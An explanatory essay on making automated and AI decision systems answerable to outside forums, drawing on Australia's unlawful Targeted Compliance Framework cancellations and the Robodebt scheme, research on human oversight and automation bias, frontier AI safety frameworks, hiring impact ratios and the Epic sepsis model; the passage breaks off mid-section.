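# Independent accountability for AI systems that make decisions on their own

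## What independent accountability means for AI systems that decide

Independent accountability for AI means making an organisation answer to outsiders for what its automated systems do, through arrangements such as audits, tests, incident investigations, appeals and sanctions. These arrangements matter most where software acts without a person reviewing each case, as it now does when it refuses benefits, filters job applicants, drives cars or works through long computer tasks.

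A case from Australia shows how such a decision can go wrong for years. Australians who claim unemployment payments must attend appointments, apply for jobs and complete other set tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, repeated failures lead to penalties. The heaviest is cancellation, which means the person loses four weeks of income and has to apply again. Until April 2022, the law required a penalty once an official found persistent failures and no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and from then on officials also had to consider whether cancellation suited the person's circumstances, for example where someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

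The software stayed the same, so when an official recorded a failure without a reasonable excuse, it cancelled the payment at once, and nobody took the extra step that the law now required. The fullest account is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies. Its follow-up, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), put the total at 985 unlawful decisions affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

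Few people could have discovered the error. Job seekers could see that their payments had stopped, but the letters explained penalties poorly and the official guidance on reviews and complaints was, in the Ombudsman's words, "vague and incoherent". The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) made the scheme's policy, and Services Australia handled the payments. Both ran quality checks, but on the assumption that the automatic step was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else, two months after a royal commission had reported on Robodebt, an earlier scheme of automated welfare debts. DEWR took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations, and it first briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024.

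### What counts as a system that decides

An autonomous decision system is an AI or other automated system whose outputs take effect without a person deciding each case. It can be a program that applies written rules rather than one that learns from data. People have a larger role in two other arrangements. In decision support, the software offers a score or a recommendation and a person decides. Under human approval, the software prepares each decision and a person must confirm it before it takes effect. The boundaries are gradual, and *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) lists seven levels from manual control to full automation.

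The Australian cancellations fit none of these labels neatly. An official judged the excuse in every case, but no person decided whether to cancel. So when an organisation reports that a human takes part in its decisions, it is worth asking which question the human answers and whether the outcome depends on that answer alone.

Any such system has a developer, which builds the system or the model inside it, and an operator, which uses it to make decisions or carry out tasks. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is an operator. A company that builds and runs its own driverless taxis is both a developer and an operator.

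### Three meanings of "operating as intended"

Policy documents often call for AI systems to work properly without defining what that means. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. Under *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, those who develop, deploy or operate AI systems should answer for their "proper functioning" and keep enough records for others to analyse the outputs and get answers to their inquiries. Ellen Goodman's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), written for a US government agency, calls for developers and operators to show that their systems "work as intended". In DEWR's *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department's head promised to restart the paused penalties only once the systems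 would "operate as intended and in line with the law". Both conditions are needed, because the cancellation step had worked as its operators intended for two years while breaking the law.

The phrase contains three tests. A system operates as specified if it follows the rules, thresholds and limits that its developer or operator set in the written design. It operates as claimed if it performs as well as the developer or operator has told buyers, users or the public. It operates as authorised if it does only what the operator has the power to use it for. A public agency gets that power from statute. A private operator may get it from a contract, a consent or an instruction. For example, an AI assistant that has permission only to draft invoices is not authorised to pay them.

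An invented city gives heating grants to households with less than 2,000 euros a month left after medical costs. Its software refuses every household whose total income is 2,000 euros a month or more. The software operates as specified, because the design document contains exactly that rule and the software never misapplies it. It also meets the developer's advertised rate of 95 per cent agreement with experienced caseworkers, since it agrees with them on 960 of 1,000 old applications in a trial. The other 40 applications come from households with high medical bills. The caseworkers had paid these households, as the by-law required, but the software refuses them all. It therefore fails the test of authority, although the high overall agreement rate hides this.

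A system can also break its specification and remain lawful. This happens if the design requires an answer within a day and the software takes three days, but the by-law allows thirty.

It also matters who controls the standard a system is checked against. An operator can rewrite a specification to match what the software already does, and a developer can withdraw a claim. Neither can rewrite a statute, though an agency may interpret one generously. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had planned no change of process because the 2022 amendment aimed to reflect existing practice. In effect, it had interpreted the new law in light of the old software. A check that measured the system against DEWR's own understanding of the rules would have passed it.

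### An organisation, a forum and a duty to explain

People often use "accountability" as a loose term of praise for openness or good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about European Union institutions, gave it a narrower meaning that writers on AI have since adopted. Under this definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. An organisation does not meet this definition merely by giving the public at large information on a subject of its choosing.

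All the elements appear in the Australian case. The actors were DEWR and Services Australia, and their forum was the Ombudsman. DEWR's head also appeared before a Senate committee. DEWR explained that its policy staff had thought its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers had thought the policy staff understood the amendment. The Ombudsman also questioned Services Australia about how it had weighed the change from "must" to "may", and the agency could produce no record of its reasoning. In August 2025, the Ombudsman gave its judgment that the agencies' actions were contrary to law. The immediate consequences were bad publicity and seven recommendations.

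Whether recommendations are enough depends on what counts as a consequence. Bovens distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information by the possibility of a sanction, even if none follows. But he deliberately chose the wider word "consequences". Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress, because a parliament can take up their findings and press the minister, who can press the agency. On this view, the Ombudsman's inquiry was accountability, even though its force came from other institutions.

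Novelli and colleagues apply the scheme to AI with the example of a bank that uses an AI system to grant loans. The bank is answerable to a customer for the algorithm that rates creditworthiness. If the data behind the algorithm are discriminatory, the customer can ask for an explanation and may obtain a revised decision. They add that an accountability relation requires both sides to recognise the forum's authority, the forum to be able to question the actor, and the scrutiny to limit the actor's power. They conclude that an organisation accountable only to itself is not accountable.

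The AI system cannot take the bank's place in this relation. A language model can produce reasons for a decision on request, but giving reasons is only one of the elements of accountability. The system has no money, licence or office to lose, and an order to retrain or withdraw it is a loss to the operator. People in organisations chose its training data, its thresholds and the cases it handles, and they can choose differently next time. An examiner, meaning any outside person or body that checks a system or its operator, should treat a system's explanation of itself as one more piece of evidence to test.

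Some writers speak of accountable AI systems. Novelli and colleagues describe accountability as a virtue that systems should acquire through clear goals and a clear division of responsibilities among the people around them. This usage goes back to Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), which separated accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A well-documented system is easier to check, but the mechanism still needs a forum and an organisation that must answer to it.

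A forum that holds the organisation answerable as a whole can also avoid what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that an outsider cannot tell who did what. DEWR's policy staff and lawyers, who each relied on the other's knowledge, are an example. AI makes this approach harder because the developer and the operator are often separate companies, and each can blame the other.

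### Who checks, and how

An organisation's own staff carry out internal checks. A contracted check comes from an outside firm that the organisation hires. A fully outside check comes from a body that the organisation neither chooses nor pays, such as a regulator, a court or an ombudsman.

The Australian case involved all of these. Internal quality control missed the unlawful cancellations, but hired lawyers spotted them. The consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the software in June 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of the software's decisions. These checks were useful even though DEWR paid for them, because they found faults that staff had missed. But DEWR decided when to act on the lawyers' advice, and it kept cancelling payments for months after receiving a draft opinion in March 2024. The Ombudsman could investigate without DEWR's consent and publish the result.

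Checks also differ in what sets them off and what comes out at the end.

| Check | Who starts it | What it examines | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The organisation, a customer or a regulator, sometimes because a law requires it | A system or organisation, against stated criteria | A reported conclusion on whether it meets them |
| Evaluation | A developer, a researcher or a public testing body | What a system does or can do | Measurements, with or without a verdict on compliance |
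| Inspection | A regulator with legal powers | Records, premises and systems in use | A finding of compliance or breach, sometimes with an order |
| Investigation | A regulator, ombudsman or accident body, usually after harm or a complaint | A particular failure and its causes | An explanation and recommendations |
| Appeal | The person whom a decision affects | That one decision | A decision upheld, changed or annulled |

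Many definitions of an audit include independence, so Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a check by the product team an evaluation or an assurance exercise. Tests before release have to imitate the expected use, while auditors working after release can study what the system actually did. Outsiders can take part before release only if the developer chooses or is legally required to invite them.

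Each form of check misses something. A job seeker who won an appeal in 2023 could have recovered a payment while the software kept cancelling other people's. Testing the software against its own rules would have revealed nothing wrong with the cancellation step. Only an examiner who compared the whole process with the amended statute could have found the fault.

### From information to correction

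Even a thorough audit yields only information. As Diakopoulos points out, a regulator, a court or a citizens' group still has to understand it and act on it. The audited organisation will contest what it can, and weak methods give it more to contest. Goodman similarly argued that publishing a model's training data or performance limits does not make a company accountable, though regulators, litigants and customers may use what they learn. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that duties to be transparent or to explain decisions have little effect unless somebody must answer for breaching them.

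In Australia, much remained to be done after the finding of illegality. By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received compensation, averaging about 1,445 Australian dollars each. The Ombudsman judged the compensation method neither fair nor reasonable because job seekers had to find old records to support further claims, even though the agency had made the error. As of late 2026, DEWR has restarted two other parts of the scheme and expects to resume the remaining paused powers in early 2027.

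Goodman's report, which drew on more than 1,400 public comments, described accountability as a chain in which information supports independent evaluation, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. For a system that keeps making decisions, the steps have to form a loop. Somebody sets a standard. The developer and operator keep evidence of what the system does and let others see it. An independent examiner compares the evidence with the standard and reaches a finding. The finding leads to a consequence that gives the operator reason to act, and the operator corrects the system. Bovens describes this effect as learning, in which regular feedback and the prospect of sanctions push an organisation to improve. Correction must also be technically possible, and the OECD (2024) asks for mechanisms that let people safely override, repair or retire a system that behaves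 badly.

The corrected system also has to meet the standard. Two faults in the same software had kept job seekers under threat of penalties for too long. DEWR had earlier repaired them, but in February 2024 it discovered that the repairs had created a new fault, which had imposed 99 wrongful penalties on 73 people.

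## Why checks inside the organisation miss faults

Operators of automated systems usually have staff who test the software, sample its decisions and handle complaints. The argument for outside checks is that these staff will still miss some faults. Software applies the same rule to every case, so a fault in the rule is repeated across many decisions. The people it harms often cannot see the fault because each of them sees only one decision. The operator may save money through the fault or bear little of the harm, so it has little reason to look for it. Staff who do look tend to share the operator's assumptions, and they answer to its managers. Some faults will therefore persist until somebody outside the organisation can find them and be heard.

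Any of these claims could be false in a given case. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, ran from 2015 to 2019. It allows an unusually close test of the claims because a royal commission later heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to the Department of Human Services (DHS), the predecessor of Services Australia. The tax office instead held the total each employer had paid the person over a year or some shorter period. DHS had long compared the two figures and treated a large mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year its compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, where doubts remained, asked employers for exact pay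 records.

Robodebt removed most of that work. The royal commission's overview chapter, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the new procedure. DHS wrote to recipients, telling them to go online and explain the mismatch. If a recipient did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Where the average exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefit, the software treated the person as overpaid. DHS then demanded the money, often with a 10 per cent penalty. It could deduct the debt from current benefits, seize a tax refund or use debt collectors.

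A simplified example shows the error. A woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no pay. While on benefit she correctly reports that she earns nothing, so she owes nothing. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and assumes A$1,000 in each. Suppose that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. Each of her 13 payments then appears too high by half of A$850, which is A$425, and the false debt is

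13 × A$425 = A$5,525.

A 10 per cent penalty would raise the debt to A$6,077.50. If the employer had reported the exact dates she worked, the software would have spread the money over the 13 fortnights of the job, and no debt would have appeared. But employers only had to report the financial year. Averaging over a whole year is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people who claim benefits have irregular work.

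The government identified 866,857 possible overpayments in three financial years and later added more years. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

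The online system also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. Fixing every bug would still have left the unlawful debts in place, because they came from the averaging step, which worked as designed. That step was not authorised, since the Social Security Act tied entitlement to actual fortnightly income.

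### Warnings inside the government

People in the government had noticed the problem before the scheme began. In October 2014, DHS described its idea to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy. DSS's own lawyers warned in November that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, according to the legal magazine LSJ. DSS policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong. Inside DHS, an assistant director objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside experts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that her director shared her reservations but felt under time pressure to carry on.

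In February 2015, DHS told two ministers in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. By early March, the version for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. It also falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), a DHS manager intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing this proposal. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved it on 25 March.

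More warnings followed once the scheme was running. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. DSS neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report for DHS, but DHS never took delivery of it.

Lawyers and officials inside the government found the fault several times, but they had no power to stop the scheme. The people who had that power either did not hear of their advice or did not act on it.

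### Outside bodies that lacked evidence or force

By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about people with demonstrably false debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation that covered the scheme's legality. DSS obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The royal commission found that DSS sent the Ombudsman this opinion but did not include the 2014 advice.

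When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for the earlier legal advice, DSS handed it over but falsely claimed that DHS had since met the lawyers' concerns by giving recipients a chance to correct the tax data. The plan had always included that chance. DSS withheld the instructions the lawyers had worked from, which would have shown that the claim was untrue. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or attempted to. It did not refer her or the DHS manager for prosecution, because some of the key evidence would not have been admissible in a criminal court.

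The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the robodebt scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials then used the report against critics as proof that the scheme was legal. Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, later told the royal commission that she had never seen several 2014 documents on its legal problems. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), she said the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had had that advice.

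Missing documents explain only part of the failure. Before it reported, the Ombudsman's office had two contradictory pieces of advice and a weak explanation of the difference. *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the royal commission criticised the acting Ombudsman for not seeking outside legal advice and found that the Ombudsman's report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". In this respect the investigation may have been worse than none, because it gave the departments an independent opinion to cite.

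The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual government decisions, got the law right. From 2017, several of its members cancelled debts, ruling that an average could not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. DHS disagreed but did not appeal. It recalculated the debts in those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, but an appeal to the second level would have made them public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explained. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read an important 2017 ruling. She said her staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

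Two lawsuits in the Federal Court in 2019 ended averaging. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised DHS that no statute allowed it to infer a debt from an average. DHS avoided a ruling by recalculating the applicant's debt as zero. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, as the lawyers had suggested. He confirmed in September that an average could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's pay had been steady. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income could not show that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, five years after the first legal advice, a minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts on averages alone. Recipients began a class action the same day, and the refunds followed in 2020.

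A 2021 Federal Court judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, held that the government could have avoided the hardship of the Robodebt scheme if it had followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level social security rulings, requiring agencies by law to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. Services Australia says the government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle.

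### Testing the argument for outside checks

Robodebt repeated its errors at scale, but software is not the only cause of repetition. A staff manual with an unlawful instruction can spread the same error through a whole office. Automation made each further case cost almost nothing to process, and it removed the officers who might have noticed that a result made no sense. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (2022), a guide to governing AI inside companies by Caetano, Davis and colleagues, describes the discretion of front-line staff as a safeguard that disappears when a machine takes over. The guide also notes that human decisions suffer from bias and inconsistency. A well-built system may therefore make fewer errors in total, but the remaining ones may all affect the same kind of person. Repetition also has an advantage, because an operator that finds the faulty rule can look up everyone it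 affected.

Many recipients knew that their debts were wrong, so the claim that victims cannot see the fault is only partly true here. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister and named averaging as the cause. But recipients lacked the information to prove that their debts were wrong. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and DHS asked about earnings from up to five years before, although it had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Nobody outside the government knew of the 2014 advice, and few people knew of the tribunal's rulings. Other faults are harder to see. Someone who receives a false debt at least has a letter to dispute, but a job applicant whom software filters out may never learn that software was involved.

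The savings target gave the government a strong motive not to look closely at the scheme. It expected the scheme to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a package of measures would save over five years. The simplified example shows why occasional defeats at the tribunal did not remove this motive. If 1,000 people each receive the false debt of A$5,525, and 50 of them win appeals while the rest pay, the department loses A$276,250 and keeps about A$5.25 million. The motive is weaker when faults drive away the operator's customers or expose it to large damages. In Robodebt the government did eventually bear the costs, but only after recipients had gone to court. Risk and compliance professionals told Caetano and colleagues that private organisations, too, often reward staff for understating risks.

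Large companies commonly divide internal control into three "lines of defence". The business unit manages its own risks, a compliance department advises and checks it, and internal auditors report to the board. Caetano and colleagues argue that AI can weaken all three, since managers may not be able to read rules that a machine has learned from data, and auditors cannot question a model as they would an employee. Shared assumptions also weaken internal checks. They explain the unlawful benefit cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework, where internal quality checks relied on the assumption that the automatic step was lawful, but not Robodebt, where insiders disagreed openly until their managers prevailed.

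When people in an organisation share a false assumption, a hired consultant or law firm may be enough to provide a fresh view. But if the organisation suppresses unwelcome findings, it needs a reviewer it cannot overrule. Clayton Utz and PwC were both outsiders, yet the departments could leave their work in draft or refuse to collect it.

Being outside the organisation did not by itself make checks on Robodebt effective. The Ombudsman lacked documents and did not press the legal question, and DHS applied the tribunal's rulings only to individual cases. The lawsuits succeeded because they forced the government to get an answer from its own senior lawyer that it could not ignore. The evidence is also biased towards failures of internal checks, because no royal commission examines a fault that staff repair before release. Cases such as Robodebt therefore show that internal checks can fail badly,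 but not how often they do.

### The human reviewer

Robodebt had few human reviewers because its savings depended on doing without them. The main check on each debt was the recipient's reply. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and DHS deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters. An obvious remedy is for an official or employee to review each decision before it takes effect, and many laws rely on this.

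*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, while others required that a person keep the final say. The strictest required "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system, can override it and considers other information. Green objected that an agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything, and that none of the documents defined "meaningful".

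Green's main objection was that people are bad at the task. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in fields such as aviation. In a 1999 experiment that Green cites, university students on a simulated flight task made both kinds of error when an automated aid gave no alert or gave wrong advice.

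People also make mistakes when they override an algorithm. Green cited American judges who often overrode risk scores, but mostly to detain defendants whom the scores would have released. Explaining the algorithm's output did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more. However, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their system's errors.

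A high rate of overrides is weak evidence that a reviewer reduces errors. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer overturns 60 decisions, 20 that were wrong and 40 that were right. This leaves 30 of the old errors and adds 40 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 70. To know whether a reviewer helps, an operator has to check a sample of the final decisions against the correct answers.

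Green's survey predates the spread of large language models, but newer experiments have had similar results. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of the largest, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid money. They used the results to train two kinds of model to predict who would make a good employee or borrower. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind left out both characteristics.

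In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals still followed both kinds of advice equally often, in 55 per cent of cases.

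Participants rejected the advice almost half the time, but they rejected biased advice no more often than fair advice, and the generic models biased their choices against women and Italians. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants also overrode fair advice to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

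The design gave participants some reason to accept biased advice. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and the generic models predicted this somewhat more accurately, at about 92 per cent against 85 per cent (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Real employers face a similar temptation if a discriminatory model appears more profitable.

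*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, found much stronger deference. It asked 528 people to screen résumés with the help of simulated AI models, some of which favoured applicants of particular races. Participants showed little bias when they worked without advice, but shifted towards the model's preferences when they received it. When the model's bias was severe, they followed it about 90 per cent of the time, according to the university's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The recommendations could sway even people who thought them poor or unimportant. HR Dive reported that bias was 13 per cent lower among participants who had first taken a test of their unconscious associations. The résumés were AI-written and the hiring decisions were not real, so the figures may not apply to working recruiters.

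The two experiments measured different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Both indicate that telling people about a bias, or letting them notice it, does not reliably protect the applicants. Researchers at the Berlin institute HIIG consider human judgement indispensable in credit lending, particularly for ambiguous applications, but the experiments give reason not to assume that reviewers will catch a fault when nobody has measured whether they do.

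There is less evidence about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who supervise such agents, notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. A reviewer who sees an agent's finished work may know little about the choices that led to it.

A similar problem exists in simpler systems. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only the results, not the important decisions made much earlier, such as what the system should optimise. For example, an official who checked the arithmetic of each Robodebt notice would have found it correct. Santoro also criticises outside audits because they often come too late, and wants legislators and agencies to set limits on a system before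 anyone uses it.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent errors may still be blamed for them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

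A well-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The ride-hailing company Uber was testing the car in Arizona with an operator behind the wheel. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator's attention to lapse, and it alerted her only 0.2 seconds before the impact, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. She was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road, but Uber had designed that job, and people are poor at staying alert while a machine does nearly everything for them.

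Green sees the same shift of blame in government. If an official nominally has the final say, the agency's leaders and the software's vendor can treat each bad outcome as that official's mistake. Green proposes that agencies instead be required to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that any planned human review works. The public would be able to examine and reject that justification. This would place responsibility on the people who decided to use the system rather than on the individual reviewer.

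### What insiders can do better

The argument for outside checks can be overstated, because insiders know how a system works, what its designers tried and where it has failed before. They can see trade secrets and security details that a company would not show outsiders, and they can switch the system off the same day. Lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services identified the central flaw in Robodebt, the government's automated welfare debt scheme, about two years before the newspapers did. An outsider who starts with a finished product and has a few weeks to study it has none of these advantages.

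The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work. It says that few organisations can test such models rigorously and securely, and that repeating a developer's tests requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and sometimes technology that the developer cannot safely share. Even then, it says, the results may differ because the models do not always give the same answer twice.

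The Forum's members have an interest in keeping control of the assessments, but its account of what outsiders can add is useful. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's tests and reasoning, while in a robustness assessment they choose different methods and may try to break the safeguards. Outsiders can also supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology. Confirmation takes fewer resources, but outsiders are more likely to adopt the developer's assumptions. The Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt resembled a confirmatory assessment, since it checked the scheme's rules against the departments' account of the law. An independent reading of the statute would have been closer to a robustness assessment.

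Outside assessment can complement internal work only if the internal work is good, and the published evidence from frontier developers is not encouraging. Twelve AI companies have issued safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with a range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic.

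Independent oversight within the companies was especially rare. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not say who would make the final decision. An employee who found a serious problem could point to little in these documents if a manager wanted to release the model anyway.

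The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it promises. Some of the criteria may also suit nuclear power better than a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues partly acknowledge. But they calculated that a company that matched its best competitor on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. On governance, it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20 per cent. Most developers could therefore strengthen their internal checks considerably by copying one another, without waiting for new research or an outside examiner.

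## Stating what a system should do and testing whether it does it

Internal and external reviewers both need a standard to compare the system with. Operators usually begin with a purpose, such as finding good job applicants or catching a dangerous infection early. Somebody has to turn that purpose into a standard that can be tested, and the choices they make can determine the result before anyone runs the software.

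### From a purpose to a conclusion

Suppose a retailer uses software to decide which applicants to hire for warehouse jobs. The software's purpose is to find people who will do the job well. To check whether it does, an examiner needs a criterion, or measurable standard, which could be that at least 80 per cent of the people it picks do the job satisfactorily. The metric is the quantity to calculate, such as the share of new staff who pass their six-month review. The test is the procedure that produces the number, and the examiner might look up the reviews of the last 500 recruits. The conclusion is the claim that the result supports, in this case that this version of the software met the criterion for this job, at this retailer, over that period.

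"Doing the job well" may mean working fast, working carefully or staying for years, and each meaning favours different applicants. If the retailer never says which it wants, the vendor can wait for the results and report whichever result looks best. Carnegie Mellon University's 2023 policy memo *Toward AI Accountability* asked the US government for clear standards on how developers describe intended uses and measure reliability, so that users know what performance to expect and under what conditions.

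The criterion is open to abuse when the organisation being examined chooses it. If the retailer's managers write the six-month reviews and mark down older workers, software that rejects older applicants will score well. Passing a test against a written specification also proves little if the specification is wrong, as Robodebt's was.

The metric may leave out the harm. The share of recruits who pass their review does not count capable applicants whom the software rejected. A bigger sample would not help, since nobody reviews the work of people the retailer never hired. Finally, someone may apply a sound result too broadly. For example, a vendor may quote the warehouse figures to sell the same software to a bank, although the test does not show that it would work there.

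An examiner can remove much of this freedom by writing down the criterion, the metric and the pass mark before seeing any results.

### The impact ratio in hiring audits

Audits of hiring software often use a metric called the impact ratio, which New York City's hiring-audit law makes employers publish. It compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the software selects. The examiner divides one group's rate by the rate of the group that does best. Suppose the software selects 120 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women:

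- men: 120 ÷ 400 = 30 per cent
- women: 60 ÷ 300 = 20 per cent
- impact ratio for women: 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.8, the software would have had to select 72 women instead of 60.

The ratio is easy to calculate because the examiner needs only a list of applicants and outcomes, not the software's code. But it doesn't measure whether the software predicts job performance. Software that picked names at random would score close to 1, yet it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants.

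A low ratio can also have an innocent explanation. Suppose the job requires a licence, 200 of the men and 100 of the women hold one, and the software selects only licence holders. It has then chosen 60 per cent of both the qualified men and the qualified women, although the impact ratio is still 0.67. The examiner would next have to find out whether the job really needs the licence, which the selection figures do not show.

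The ratio is less reliable when there are few applicants. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap as wide as the one above would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. With a tenth as many applicants, 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain it. The ratio also depends on which outcome the examiner counts. The software rejected 70 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.875, which makes the gap look much smaller. A ratio of 0.67 is therefore a reason to investigate further, but a ratio of 0.9 does not prove that the software is fair.

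### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the health software company Epic Systems released a model that used hospital records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model alerted clinicians, who decided on treatment, so it supported decisions rather than making them on its own. It is still a useful example because outsiders have repeatedly tested the developer's claims and published the results.

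The usual metric for such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that no independent team had yet published a validation.

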